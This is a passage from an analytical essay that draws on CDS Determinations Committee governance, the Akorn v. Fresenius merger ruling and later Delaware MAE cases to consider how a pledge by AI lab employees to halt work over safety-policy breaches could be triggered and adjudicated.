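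People could also meet the invented pledge's test on purpose. An engineer who wanted a stoppage could switch off one required safeguard for a minute, run a model at the lab's highest risk level, and report the breach. Read literally, the pledge would then require 500 people to stop work for 60 days. A lab that wanted to avoid a stoppage could change its policy just before using the model.

Drafters could copy ISDA and require that the event reflect a real increase in danger. But then signers would have to agree on how dangerous the model is, which is the argument they avoided by tying the pledge to the labs' policies. Two narrower rules would cause fewer problems. The pledge could exclude any breach that someone caused in order to trigger it, and it could measure each lab against the policy in force on the day the pledge opened. An adjudicator would still have to establish the motive of whoever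 caused the breach, but that is a smaller question than how dangerous the model is.

### The Linklaters review and the new governance committee

Linklaters' review, delivered in April 2024, found general agreement that the committees usually get the answer right, though it noted that nine of the organizations it consulted sat on them. The committees answered about 20% of the previous five years' 142 questions within a week and 57% within 30 days, although a few took months. Linklaters considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk, because one serious breach could destroy the market's confidence in the system.

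Linklaters' main remedy was to give votes to up to three independent members, such as retired judges, one of whom would chair the meetings. Linklaters thought that three could block a decision by voting together, but whether they could depends on the size of the committee. If three outsiders joined the eleven firms that voted in July 2025, the firms would have 79% of the votes, just short of the 80% needed for a decision. But Linklaters also proposed a standard committee of eight dealers and four investors. Those twelve firms would have exactly 80% of the fifteen votes, enough to outvote the three outsiders.

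Linklaters also wanted a simple majority of the committee to be able to refer a hard question to an independent panel before any vote. The regulators it interviewed would have sent nearly all questions about credit events to such a panel, but Linklaters preferred to try these referrals on a smaller scale first.

Some of its less prominent proposals would be just as useful in a pledge. It recommended letting firms recuse themselves from votes in which they have a conflict of interest, and having the rules require members to decide facts on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. It also recommended a verdict of "not proven" for cases in which the evidence is too thin to support a yes. That verdict would bind the market but let anyone bring new evidence later. At present, a committee without enough evidence has to dismiss the question, keep postponing it, or announce that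 no credit event occurred, which it may not believe.

ISDA put the main proposals to the market and published the results that September. It reported broad support for a separate governance body, for more published information about decisions, and for up to three independent members. A significant minority objected to some of the other proposals. According to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*, the market did not approve independent audits of how member firms manage their conflicts.

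The governance committee started in July 2025 with 18 firms, including Elliott and Pimco. It has no part in the Determinations Committees' rulings. According to ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025), a rule change needs 80% of the vote and can't affect a live credit event. Ashurst notes that the governance committee's members must disclose conflicts and recuse themselves where appropriate. Firms on the Determinations Committees still have to vote even when they have a conflict.

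The new body soon went beyond what Linklaters had recommended. At its first meeting, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025) heard that it would have to choose between a panel of outside experts and a few independent members on the existing committees. In October it voted to develop the process to "generally remove market participant decision making", but left the details open and invited firms to bid to be administrator. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence had won, and said the move to a decision-making body without market participants was still to come. An S&P Global executive had been the governance committee's first chair, but S&P and the other infrastructure firms recused themselves from the selection, which was easy because plenty of other members remained.

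| Linklaters' recommendation | Market's response in 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate body to oversee the rules | Broad support | Created in July 2025 |
| Up to three independent members | Broad support | None appointed; a wider change is planned |
| Published reasons for decisions | Broad support | Draft rule, March 2026 |
| Written arguments from market participants | Supported | No rule yet |
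| Eight dealers and four investors | Supported | No rule yet |
| Early referral to an independent panel | No clear result announced | A similar idea was under discussion in February 2026 |
| Audits of members' conflict procedures | Not approved | Dropped |
| Recusal for conflicts of interest | Not part of the consultation | No rule yet |

In July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) also took up a question that Linklaters had left for a wider review. It told the Determinations Committees to draft a procedure for receiving confidential information. The procedure would apply only where the confidentiality terms and the law allow the information to be disclosed to the Determinations Committees or their lawyers.

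### Signers who judge their own pledge

Signers who vote on whether their own pledge has been triggered also have a stake in the answer. Some will lean towards no because after a yes they may lose two months' pay, or their jobs if the employer retaliates, whereas a no lets them keep working without breaking a promise. Others will lean towards yes because they have wanted a pause for years and the pledge means others would join them. A panel drawn from both groups is no more reliably balanced than a committee of dealers and investors, since its members might all lean the same way.

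Signers could not all recuse themselves, because nobody would be left to decide. People at the swap firms told Bloomberg the same about their own committee. A narrower rule could work, with panel members stepping aside if they had built or tested the model in question, had reported the alleged breach, or held an unusually large amount of the lab's stock. Reserve members would take their places to keep the number of votes the same. The panel should still be able to question the people who step aside, since they may know the most about the model, as the experience with drug advisers suggests.

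Outside members would help more, because they keep their salaries whatever the answer. On a panel of eleven with an 80% rule, three outsiders could stop the eight signers from declaring a trigger event on thin evidence or dismissing a good case. The outsiders would need a fixed fee whatever the result, and they shouldn't work for a lab or for a group that campaigns for a pause. But they would know less about the technology than the signers. Linklaters' answer for swaps was a published briefing that sets out the arguments on both sides, and a pledge could use one too. Someone would have to write the case against a trigger event even if no signer wanted to make it.

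Published reasons would matter more to signers than to swap traders, because a signer has to decide whether to walk out because of the ruling, while a trader gets paid under the contract whether or not the ruling persuades anyone. The panel should publish the facts it accepted, how it read the disputed words, and the evidence it lacked. It should also publish dissenting opinions, which the committees' draft rule would normally leave out. Publishing each vote by name is riskier than it is for banks, which can defend their votes to a regulator, since an engineer who votes against her employer may lose her job. The panel could publish the outsiders' votes by name and only a total for the signers, but readers then couldn't check whether any particular signer had voted out of self-interest.

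## Akorn v. Fresenius: how a court found that a material adverse effect had occurred

Courts take much longer than the swap committees to decide whether a trigger event has occurred, but they can use unpublished evidence. In April 2017 the German drug company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. A year later Fresenius refused to complete the purchase, arguing among other things that Akorn had suffered a material adverse effect (MAE), meaning serious and lasting harm to its business. A Delaware court agreed, and according to *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn* (Micheletti and Atkins, 2018), this was the first time under Delaware law that a buyer could end a merger because of an MAE found after a trial.

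### The gap between signing and closing

A buyer rarely pays for a company on the day it signs the merger contract. The seller's shareholders and competition authorities first have to approve the deal, which can take a year. During that time the seller still runs the business, but the price is fixed. Without a way out, the buyer would have to pay the full price even if the business collapsed, but an unrestricted right to leave would give the seller little assurance that the sale would go through.

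An MAE clause is a compromise between the two. The buyer must complete the purchase unless something bad enough happens to the target first. The Akorn contract defined an MAE, with a long list of exceptions, as anything with a "material adverse effect" on the company's business, results or finances. That definition repeats the term it is supposed to define and sets no threshold for how far profits must fall or for how long, so judges have had to work that out.

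### The test before 2018

*IBP v. Tyson* (2001) supplied the basic idea. Tyson, a chicken producer, wanted to get out of buying the beef producer IBP, whose quarterly earnings had dropped by 64%. The judge, Leo Strine, held that this was not an MAE. Cattle supplies go through well-known cycles, a harsh winter had hurt both companies, and by spring IBP was recovering. Strine wrote that the harm had to matter to a reasonable buyer with a long-term view and threaten the company's overall earning power for a significant time, and that a "short-term hiccup in earnings" should not be enough.

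Strine admitted that he was torn. If IBP had continued at the pace of its bad quarter, it would have earned about $200 million a year, roughly half its five-year average of $386 million. He thought a year like that would matter to a reasonable buyer. Whether the bad quarter was part of an MAE therefore depended on what came after it.

*Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), a dispute over the sale of a chemical company, held that the party that wants to be excused from the deal, usually the buyer, has to prove the harm unless the contract clearly provides otherwise. The court called that burden heavy. It also said that courts should compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so that seasonal variation isn't mistaken for a decline, and should ask whether the damage will last for years rather than months. Huntsman's decline was not close to an MAE. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation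 and amortization (EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit) were only 3% lower in 2007 than in 2006, and even the buyer's own forecast for 2008 was only 11% below 2007.

Together, the two cases made courts much more likely to miss a trigger that had occurred than to find one that hadn't. A buyer who was right about the harm but couldn't prove it would last still had to pay.

### Falling profits and anonymous letters

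Fresenius had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in cash and take on about $450 million of Akorn's debt. On the day of signing, at Fresenius's request, Akorn publicly repeated its forecast of at least $1.01 billion in revenue for 2017. Akorn's shareholders approved the merger on 19 July. Two days later, Akorn told Fresenius that second-quarter revenue was $199 million, against a plan of $243 million.

*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018), the ruling that decided the case, describes how Fresenius reacted. Its chief executive, Stephan Sturm, asked his team whether he could cancel the deal, and they told him not yet. Akorn's chief executive assured him that most of the causes were temporary. In September, after Akorn missed another sales target, Sturm wrote in an email, "I'm afraid we've got to build our legal case." But his lawyers, who knew *IBP* and *Hexion*, advised that Fresenius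 had no clear grounds to terminate, even though Akorn's operating income had by then fallen 84% in a single quarter.

On 5 October 2017 Fresenius received a letter from an anonymous whistleblower alleging that Akorn was breaking regulatory rules when it developed new drugs. A longer version in November added allegations about quality control. A third letter, in January 2018, alleged that employees at one site had hidden information from Fresenius.

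An anonymous letter proves very little, but the merger contract contained an access clause, which gave Fresenius reasonable access to Akorn's staff, premises and records until the deal closed. Buyers bargain for such clauses so they can check whether the conditions for closing have been met. On 16 November Fresenius told Akorn about the letters and sent a formal notice that it would use the clause to investigate.

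Fresenius hired lawyers from Sidley Austin who specialized in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and a consulting firm, Lachman, to examine the data. Between 11 December and 5 January they visited four Akorn sites and interviewed 40 employees. At every site they found serious problems with data integrity, which is a drug company's ability to prove that its test results are real and unaltered.

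The two companies had first argued over what Fresenius could do with its findings. Akorn's lawyers drafted an agreement that described the work as a joint investigation to help the merger close, which would have made the results hard to use against Akorn. Fresenius refused to sign. Under the final version, either company could use anything it learned if a dispute arose between them.

Akorn decided not to investigate the letters itself. Laster concluded that the company didn't want to find anything that would put the merger at risk. Its lawyers mostly just followed Sidley's investigation, but while preparing employees for Sidley's interviews, they came across a fabrication. In 2012 a laboratory supervisor had written test results for an antibiotic into a colleague's notebook, apparently without having done the tests. Akorn had sent the figures to the FDA. In August 2017, four months after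 the merger was signed, Akorn's head of quality approved another submission that relied on the figures, although two colleagues had told him they were probably false. Laster believed that he knew they were false and didn't want to alert Fresenius by withdrawing the application.

Akorn reported the matter to the FDA in March 2018, in a presentation that Laster called misleading. Akorn presented the head of quality's excuse as a finding of the investigation, though the lawyer who led the investigation had not found the excuse satisfactory.

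On 18 April Fresenius offered to extend the closing deadline to the end of August so that Akorn could finish its own inquiries. Akorn declined, and Fresenius terminated the contract on 22 April.

### Eleven weeks to trial

Akorn sued the next day and asked the court to order Fresenius to complete the purchase. Neither company came from Delaware, but a year earlier they had agreed in their contract that Delaware courts would decide disputes under Delaware law. The case went to the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides business disputes without a jury. Akorn asked for a quick trial, and Laster granted it over Fresenius's objection.

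The lawyers had eleven weeks to prepare. They took 54 depositions, which are interviews under oath before a trial, and submitted 1,892 exhibits. Nine witnesses to the facts and seven experts testified at the trial, which ran from 9 to 13 July.

Fresenius had to prove the facts behind its termination by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard. Akorn had to meet the same standard to show that Fresenius had broken the contract first. But Akorn would have needed "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, to get an order forcing Fresenius to buy it.

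Akorn mainly argued that Fresenius regretted the price and went looking for an excuse to leave. This was partly true. Laster found that by November 2017 Fresenius's executives had decided to get out of the deal if they had a valid reason, and some evidence suggested that they had wanted the investigators to be harsher on Akorn, which the investigators resisted. But the contract let Fresenius leave whatever its motive, provided that the stated events had occurred and Fresenius was not itself in material breach. Fresenius had broken its promise to do everything necessary for antitrust approval, but only for about a week, and Laster held that this breach was not material.

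Fresenius had at least as large a stake in the ruling as any bank on a Determinations Committee has in the committee's decisions, but the court decided the case and Fresenius had no vote, which made its motives much less dangerous. Likewise, a signer who badly wants a stoppage can still submit good evidence of a trigger event, provided that somebody else decides what the evidence proves.

### Three separate grounds

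Laster ruled for Fresenius on 1 October 2018 in a 246-page opinion. He found that Fresenius had three independent reasons not to go through with the merger.

The first was harm to the business as a whole. Laster followed *Hexion* and compared each quarter after signing with the same quarter a year earlier:

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating income | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
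| July–September 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| October–December 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| January–March 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100% means a profit turned into a loss. For 2017 as a whole, Akorn's EBITDA fell by 86%, or by 51% on the company's adjusted figures. Laster did not set a minimum fall for an MAE, but he cited a leading treatise's observation that most courts have found one when profits fell by 40% or more.

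To show that the decline would last, Fresenius pointed to its causes. New competitors had started selling versions of Akorn's three top products, which pushed prices down, and Akorn had lost an important contract. Akorn's chief executive agreed in court that he had no reason to think the competitors would leave. IBP could expect its results to improve in spring, but Akorn had no similar reason to expect a recovery. Stock analysts had cut their forecasts of Akorn's EBITDA for 2018, 2019 and 2020 by 63% to 67%, while their forecasts for similar companies had fallen by only 11% to 15%.

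Akorn replied that Fresenius could still make money on the deal, especially with the savings from combining the two businesses. Laster rejected this because the contract defined an MAE by what happened to Akorn, not by what Akorn was worth to Fresenius. Akorn also argued that the whole generic drug industry was struggling, a risk that one of the contract's exceptions assigned to the buyer, but Laster rejected this too.

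Fresenius's second ground was that Akorn had made false statements about its compliance with regulations. A seller in a merger vouches for facts about itself, called representations. Akorn had represented that it complied with FDA rules and had not made untrue statements to the agency. Under the contract, Fresenius could terminate only if the difference between the company Akorn had described and the real one "would reasonably be expected to" result in an MAE, and Akorn couldn't fix the problem by the closing deadline.

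In 2016 Akorn hired a consultant, John Avellanet, to inspect its plant in Decatur, Illinois. He found that any employee could change or delete electronic data, and that Akorn had not used the function that would have recorded who did so. He ranked Akorn among the three worst of more than 120 drug companies he had assessed, and said he wouldn't expect some of its failures even at "a company that made Styrofoam cups". By the time of the trial, Akorn's later inspectors had reported on five sites and found major problems at all of them.

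Akorn put the cost at $44 million over about three years, assuming that nobody would find more bad data, that it would not have to recall any product, and that its new drugs would not be delayed. Fresenius thought that Akorn would have to redo work on its most valuable products, and suspend sales and postpone launches while it checked the data. Fresenius estimated that this would reduce Akorn's value by 37%, from $5.2 billion to $3.3 billion. The judge estimated the loss at about $900 million, or 21% of the $4.3 billion that Fresenius had agreed to pay for the shares.

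Akorn's 21% loss and IBP's 64% loss measure different things. IBP lost 64% of one quarter's earnings, while Akorn lost 21% of its value. A company's value depends on all its expected future earnings, so the 21% figure already takes into account how long the damage would last. Akorn also could not repair the damage in time. It estimated that it needed three years, and the closing deadline was two days after Fresenius terminated.

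The third ground was Akorn's conduct between signing and closing. Akorn had promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to run its business normally "in all material respects". To show that Akorn had broken this promise, Fresenius had to prove only a failure that mattered, not an MAE. Most of the evidence concerned work that Akorn had stopped because of the merger. It replaced regular audits at some sites with checks on old findings, which would not reveal new problems. It ended the consultant's inspections, and its IT department refused to work on data integrity. By March 2018 the Decatur plant had completed only 32% of the corrections the consultant's report called for, and a second plant had not started.

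The collapse in earnings gave Fresenius the right to refuse to close, but not to terminate the contract before the deadline. The false representations and the failure to run the business normally each allowed Fresenius to terminate immediately, as long as it was not in material breach itself.

### When a forecast is enough

When Fresenius terminated the agreement, much of the damage on the second ground had not yet happened. Akorn was still selling its products, and the FDA had not punished it for the false data. Fresenius could still rely on that damage because of the words "would reasonably be expected to".

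Laster explained that the standard is objective, so Fresenius's own fears were not enough. An MAE can occur before the business feels any effect, but a mere risk of an MAE does not count. Quoting an earlier Delaware case, *Frontier Oil v. Holly* (2005), he wrote that there must be "a basis in law and in fact" for the predicted harm. A court should consider both the numbers and the kind of problem involved. False data is especially serious for a drug company, which can't sell new products unless the FDA trusts its results.

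He also cited a commentator who reads the phrase as "more likely than not". On that reading, a 30% chance of disaster would never be enough, however bad the disaster. Some signers would find that far too strict. Those who think a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should want to act at a 10% chance, by the earlier arithmetic for the standard of proof. Their pledge would need different wording, such as "creates at least a one in ten chance of", and a panel willing to state a probability.

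Fresenius had good evidence for its forecast. The people who estimated the cost had repaired similar problems at one of Fresenius's own sites in India. Experts could predict how the FDA would respond from its published policies and long record of enforcement. Akorn's lawyers had privately worried that the FDA might stop reviewing any of the company's applications. Part of the prediction came true before the ruling. In August 2018 the FDA classified the Decatur plant as in an unacceptable state of compliance and warned that it might withhold approvals. At the end of the month it issued 22 pages of findings against another plant.

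A pledge could use similar wording so that signers need not wait for harm. The invented pledge could cover a model that "would reasonably be expected to" meet the lab's highest risk level once the lab had finished testing it. This would stop a lab from avoiding the trigger by delaying the last test. It would also require the panel to predict how a new model will perform, with much less history than the experts had when predicting what the FDA would do.

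### The appeal

Akorn appealed, and the five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on 7 December, two days after the parties had submitted the case. Their three-page order, *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (2018), upheld the first two grounds and left the third undecided, because Fresenius no longer needed it. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who had been the judge in *IBP*, signed the order.

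The trial ruling came 162 days after Fresenius terminated the merger agreement, and the final decision came after 229 days, or about seven and a half months. It took this long even though the case was expedited and involved some of the best-paid lawyers in the country. The 60-day stoppage in the invented pledge could have started and finished twice before the first ruling. Fresenius could wait because it had already pulled out of the deal and its money was safe in the meantime. Signers who stopped work and then waited seven months to learn whether they had been right would be in a much worse position.

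### What a pledge panel could borrow

Ruling on several grounds makes a decision harder to overturn. Akorn would still have lost even if it had persuaded the appeal court that Laster was wrong about the duty to run the business normally. The invented pledge has only one trigger event, so a panel could rule on several grounds only if the drafters added another, such as a lab's refusal to let an agreed outsider check its safeguards.

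A panel, unlike a single judge, could then agree that the pledge applies but disagree about why. Suppose five of its eleven members think that the lab lacked a required safeguard, and four others think that it refused an inspection. Nine members believe that the pledge applies, which is enough under an 80% rule, but neither ground has a simple majority. The pledge should therefore specify whether the panel votes on the overall result or on each ground separately. Voting on the result makes missed triggers less likely, but signers may be reluctant to give up their pay if the panel can't agree on what the lab did.

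The test of size and duration would help exclude staged or trivial breaches. The engineer who switches off a safeguard for a minute, for example, would not have had a lasting effect. But Delaware courts insist on duration because a buyer normally plans to own a company for years, and that reason doesn't apply to AI, since a dangerous model could do its damage in an afternoon. Drafters could instead count a breach if it lasts more than, say, a week, or if it leads to serious harm outside the lab, however short the breach is.

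The most useful part of the case for a pledge may be how a whistleblower's letter led to an inquiry. The letter was anonymous, and nobody treated it as proof, but it was reason enough to investigate. Its writer never had to come forward, because the investigators could gather evidence from laboratory records and 40 other employees. A Determinations Committee couldn't have acted on an unsupported tip, because it needs public information before it can start. A pledge could follow Akorn instead, with one engineer's report opening an inquiry and the panel ruling only on what the inquiry found.

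But Fresenius's investigators could enter Akorn's laboratories because Akorn had signed a contract allowing it. Signers have no such contract with their own employer, and even less claim to inspect the two labs where they don't work. A lab would have to agree to inspections in advance. The argument over the joint investigation shows that the agreement should also cover who may use the findings and for what purpose.

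Fresenius did not get everything it wanted, even with an access clause. Akorn refused to let Sidley interview Avellanet and restricted who could read the documents it provided. Its lawyers never told Sidley that the head of quality had tried to agree on a story with a colleague and had offered to "eat" the draft. Laster could consider this evidence because the lawsuit gave the parties access to internal documents and sworn testimony, including a deposition from Avellanet that he relied on repeatedly in his ruling. Laster also watched the witnesses being cross-examined, and after seeing Akorn's chief executive questioned, he concluded that the executive did not regard quality as a priority.

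A panel without these powers would have had only the anonymous letters, Akorn's published accounts and the analysts' forecasts. It could probably have found that earnings had collapsed, since the figures were public and Akorn itself had blamed new competition. But it could not have established that Akorn had invented test results or frozen its work on data integrity. For signers of an AI lab pledge, a secret breach of the lab's safety policy is much more like the invented test results than the fall in earnings.

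## Why merger contracts leave the trigger vague

Lawyers could have written a numerical threshold into the Akorn contract, such as letting Fresenius refuse to close if Akorn's EBITDA fell by more than 40% for two consecutive quarters. Both sides could then have checked the published accounts to see whether the threshold had been met. A few contracts do this. In 2007 the buyers of Goodman Global, an air-conditioner maker, agreed to pay $2.65 billion on condition that the company earned at least $255 million in EBITDA that year. But such thresholds are rare, according to *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010). Commentators predicted more precise clauses after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, but most lawyers kept using vague ones both times.

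### Which risks go to whom

Once the price is fixed, a seller has less reason to look after a business that someone else will soon own. Gilson and Schwartz (2005) argue in *Understanding Macs* that material adverse effect (MAE) clauses exist to correct this. The buyer wants the seller to prepare the business for the merger, but no contract can describe that work well enough for a court to enforce it. If the buyer can back out of the deal when the company's value collapses, the seller has a reason to do the work anyway.

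The same reasoning explains the exceptions. A seller can't prevent a recession or a war, so making it bear those risks wouldn't improve its conduct. The exceptions assign these risks to the buyer, which Gilson and Schwartz consider better able to bear them.

A typical clause has three layers:

- The general test covers any event that has, or would reasonably be expected to have, a material adverse effect on the company.
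- The exceptions remove events such as a downturn in the economy or the industry, a change in the law, war, natural disasters and, since 2020, usually pandemics.
- The disproportionate-effect rule brings an excepted event back if it hurts this company more than others in its industry.

Suppose a buyer has agreed to purchase a chain of gyms that makes $100 million a year in profit. An epidemic closes every gym in the country, and many members buy exercise bikes and never return. The chain's annual profit falls to $40 million, and analysts expect it to stay there for years. This decline is large and lasting, so the epidemic passes the general test. But the contract makes an exception for epidemics, so the buyer still has to pay.

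The buyer then shows that rival chains lost only 35% of their profit, while this one lost 60% because most of its gyms are near offices that have emptied. Some contracts then count the whole 60% loss, which would probably be enough. Others count only the excess over the industry, 25 percentage points, and the buyer would have to prove that this excess alone was material.

In Delaware, the buyer has to prove the general effect, then the seller has to prove that an exception applies, and finally the buyer has to prove that the effect was disproportionate.

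A court can sometimes skip the general test of whether a decline was serious enough. Finish Line, a shoe retailer, tried to back out of its $1.5 billion purchase of Genesco. Choi and Triantis describe how a Tennessee judge blamed Genesco's decline on the general economy and found that the company had not suffered disproportionately, so she never had to apply that test.

### How an expensive trial can improve behavior

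The missing numbers have some simple explanations. Negotiators may not be able to agree on one. Bankers often get paid only if the companies sign, so they have little reason to prolong the talks. A seller who asks for detailed exit terms may make the buyer wonder what is wrong with the company. Choi and Triantis think these explanations are incomplete, because the same contracts are very precise elsewhere. Pfizer's 2009 agreement to buy Wyeth, for example, specified the exact credit ratings Pfizer needed to leave its lenders no excuse to withdraw.

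A better reason is that any single figure will sometimes mislead. A company's quarterly profit can fall by 30% because of a delayed shipment, or hold steady while its main product becomes obsolete. A judge can consider the whole situation, but judges make mistakes too, and a trial costs far more than reading a set of accounts. Choi and Triantis argue that this cost can be an advantage.

In their example, a company is worth $100 million to a buyer and $80 million to its present owner. Before the sale closes, the owner can spend $40 million on work that is hard to specify in a contract, such as keeping customers and staff loyal. Without that work, the company's value falls by half, to $50 million for the buyer and $40 million for the owner. The work is worth doing because it costs $40 million and saves the buyer $50 million.

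Suppose the price is $100 million and the buyer can leave if a published figure, such as earnings, comes in low. The figure gives the right answer 75% of the time. A seller that does the work receives $100 million and has spent $40 million, which leaves $60 million. (If the figure wrongly comes in low, the buyer still wants the company and completes the purchase.) A seller that neglects the company has a 75% chance of having to accept $50 million and a 25% chance of getting the full price anyway. On average it receives

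0.75 × $50m + 0.25 × $100m = $62.5m.

Neglect pays slightly better. The buyer can foresee this and won't offer more than $50 million.

Now replace the figure with a vague clause. The court is right only 60% of the time, and a trial costs each side $25 million. If a neglectful seller sues to enforce the deal, it has a 40% chance of winning $60 million, the difference between the price and what the damaged company is worth to it. Its expected gain is

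0.4 × $60m − $25m = −$1m.

It therefore doesn't sue, and accepts $50 million.

| What the seller ends up with | If it does the work | If it neglects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a precise figure | $60m | $62.5m |
| Contract with a vague clause | $60m | $50m |

Having a court decide whether the trigger in a vague clause has occurred costs more and is less accurate than checking a published figure. The vague clause still works better, because a seller that knows it is in the wrong doesn't think a trial is worth the money.

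This result holds only if the court is right more often than wrong. The seller must also know the truth before it sues, and must pay for the trial before it learns the verdict. The trial must cost roughly the same whether or not the seller is honest. Finally, that cost must be high enough to deter neglectful sellers but low enough that honest ones still sue. With $60 million at stake and a court that is right 60% of the time, that means between $24 million and $36 million.

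The example therefore depends on the exact cost of a trial, because a trial that cost $2 million less would no longer deter the neglectful seller. It also depends on the buyer still wanting a healthy company. If the buyer changed its mind for some other reason, an honest seller would have a 60% chance of gaining only $20 million in court, which wouldn't justify spending $25 million. Choi and Triantis acknowledge this and suggest a $60 million fee for a buyer that leaves without good reason, which would make suing worthwhile for honest sellers but still not for neglectful ones. The parties could also make the loser pay both sides' costs, and then even a $21 million trial would deter a neglectful seller. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) had proposed that contracts could adjust the burden and standard of proof for similar reasons.

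Choi and Triantis tried to show that deliberate vagueness could make sense, not that it explains most contracts. In the largest deals, legal fees are probably too small to deter anyone from suing. Akorn sued the day after Fresenius terminated, even though it had good reason to know how bad its data was. If Akorn won, it would gain the difference between the agreed price and what the company was worth on its own, and the judge estimated that the data problems alone had cut its value by about $900 million. A trial can also distract managers and expose embarrassing documents, but that didn't stop Akorn either.

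### Buyers since Akorn

Akorn's defeat might have encouraged other buyers to claim an MAE. Those who tried it in the Delaware courts over the next few years did badly:

| Case | Purchase | What went wrong | MAE? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific (2019) | Medical device maker, up to $275 million | Falsified quality records | No | Buyer had to complete |
| AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels (2020, affirmed 2021) | 15 luxury hotels, $5.8 billion | Pandemic | No | Buyer could leave for another reason |
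| Snow Phipps v. KCAKE (2021) | Cake decoration supplier, $550 million | Pandemic | No | Buyer had to complete |
| Bardy v. Hill-Rom (2021) | Heart monitor maker, $375 million | Cut in Medicare payments | No | Buyer had to complete |

A regulator's response to a breach can matter as much as the breach itself. In a case that initially resembled Akorn, Channel's head of quality had falsified documents to hide his thefts from the company, and some of the false information had gone to the FDA. But Channel told the agency when it found out and redid the work, and the FDA accepted its plan and later approved the device. The judge held that the false records had made some of Channel's representations untrue, but that Boston Scientific had no reasonable basis for expecting an MAE.

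The contract in AB Stable did not mention pandemics. The judge who had decided Akorn held that Covid-19 came under an exception for "natural disasters or calamities", so the buyer bore that risk. The buyer still got out of the deal, because the seller had closed two hotels and dismissed or furloughed many employees without asking for the buyer's consent. The seller had promised to run the business as it had in the past, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the seller broke that promise even if its response to the pandemic was reasonable. Proving what the seller had done was much easier than proving an MAE.

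Snow Phipps had agreed to sell its company in March 2020, just before the lockdowns. According to LexPlug's *Snow Phipps Group, LLC v. KCake Acquisition, Inc*, the court found that the harm was temporary and no worse than in the rest of the industry. The court also held that the buyer could not rely on its lack of a loan, because its half-hearted efforts to get one had helped cause the problem.

The Bardy case shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. Bardy's only product was a patch that records a patient's heartbeat, and a Medicare contractor cut the payment for it by 86%. The judge was not convinced that the cut would last, and the contractor had already reversed part of it. He also found that an exception for changes in health care law applied. The buyer argued that Bardy had suffered disproportionately, but the only similar company, iRhythm, faced the same cut. Bardy would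 have looked much worse off in a comparison with medical device makers in general.

More recent attempts to leave deals have mostly involved other questions. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a buyer that deliberately stalled a national security review of its purchase. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Invalidates Buyer Termination And Orders Specific Performance* (2026) reports that a data company tried to abandon a $2.35 billion purchase because antitrust approval had not arrived by the deadline, and that a judge refused to allow it in August 2026.

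The Delaware Superior Court did find an MAE in *Paragon Metal Holdings, LLC v. Smith* (2025), but in a fraud case after the sale had closed. A private equity firm, Stellex, bought the car parts maker Paragon in January 2019. The founder, Michael Smith, had represented that nothing had happened that would reasonably be expected to have an MAE, though he knew that two of the company's three largest customers planned to buy less. The judge found that the lost orders made Paragon reasonably likely to default on the loan that had financed its sale. The lost orders also threatened Paragon with bankruptcy, and the judge counted that threat as an MAE without setting a threshold for lost profit.

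The judge still ruled for Smith, because he thought Stellex had ignored obvious warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part in July 2026. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026) point out in *Are Hints Disclosures?* that the court left the MAE finding in place only because Smith had not challenged it. They also warn against reading too much into the finding, because Stellex had told its bank that Covid and a strike at General Motors contributed to the company's troubles.

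Delaware courts are known to have found an MAE in two cases so far, Akorn and Paragon, though there is no official tally. Akorn is the only one in which the finding let a buyer out of a merger. In 2018, a few months before that ruling, another Delaware judge compared MAEs to tornadoes in the state, "frequently alleged but rarely shown to exist".

### Using the clause to bargain

Buyers can benefit from an MAE claim even if they would probably lose in court. The French luxury group LVMH agreed in November 2019 to buy the jeweler Tiffany for $135 a share, or about $16.2 billion. In September 2020, after the pandemic had closed shops around the world, LVMH said it could not complete the purchase. It cited a French government request for a delay and later claimed that Tiffany had suffered an MAE. Tiffany sued in Delaware, and the court scheduled a trial for January.

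The two companies settled in late October at $131.50 a share. LVMH saved about $425 million, or 2.6% of the price, and Tiffany avoided the risk of losing the sale. Suppose, for illustration, that Tiffany would have been worth $115 a share without the deal, $20 less than the original price. A cut of $3.50 would then make sense if both sides thought LVMH had slightly more than a one in six chance of winning.

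The law professor Steven Davidoff, whom Choi and Triantis quote, thinks companies avoid numbers because a precise clause would leave much less to bargain over. A buyer can use a vague clause to push for a lower price, and a seller can use it to deny that anything material has happened. Choi and Triantis reply that any advantage one side gains in later talks is the other side's loss, so it can't explain why both would agree to the clause. In their view, vagueness helps when only the seller knows how bad the damage is, because a seller that pays to file a lawsuit shows that it expects to win. But the improvement is small in their own example, where the average loss from lawsuits and wrongly completed or abandoned deals is $11.3 million under the vague clause and $11.9 million under the precise one.

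Buyers are more likely to claim an MAE when leaving the deal any other way is expensive. The investment firm Cerberus paid a $100 million fee to leave its purchase of United Rentals and did not claim an MAE. J.C. Flowers faced a $900 million fee for abandoning its purchase of the student lender Sallie Mae, and argued in court that it owed nothing because an MAE had occurred.

The economist Antonio Macias studied a larger set of deals in *Risk Allocation and Flexibility in Acquisitions*. More than 90% of the acquisitions in his sample had an MAE clause. Contracts with more exceptions were significantly less likely to end in renegotiation or termination, but their buyers also offered lower premiums. When buyers renegotiated after an event specific to the target, the price fell by 15% on average. According to Analysis Group's *Risk Allocation and Material Adverse Events in Merger Deals*, an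 expanded sample that Macias built with David Denis includes 159 acquisitions from 1998 and 162 from 1999. About 60% of those contracts had exceptions, and the average number was just under three.

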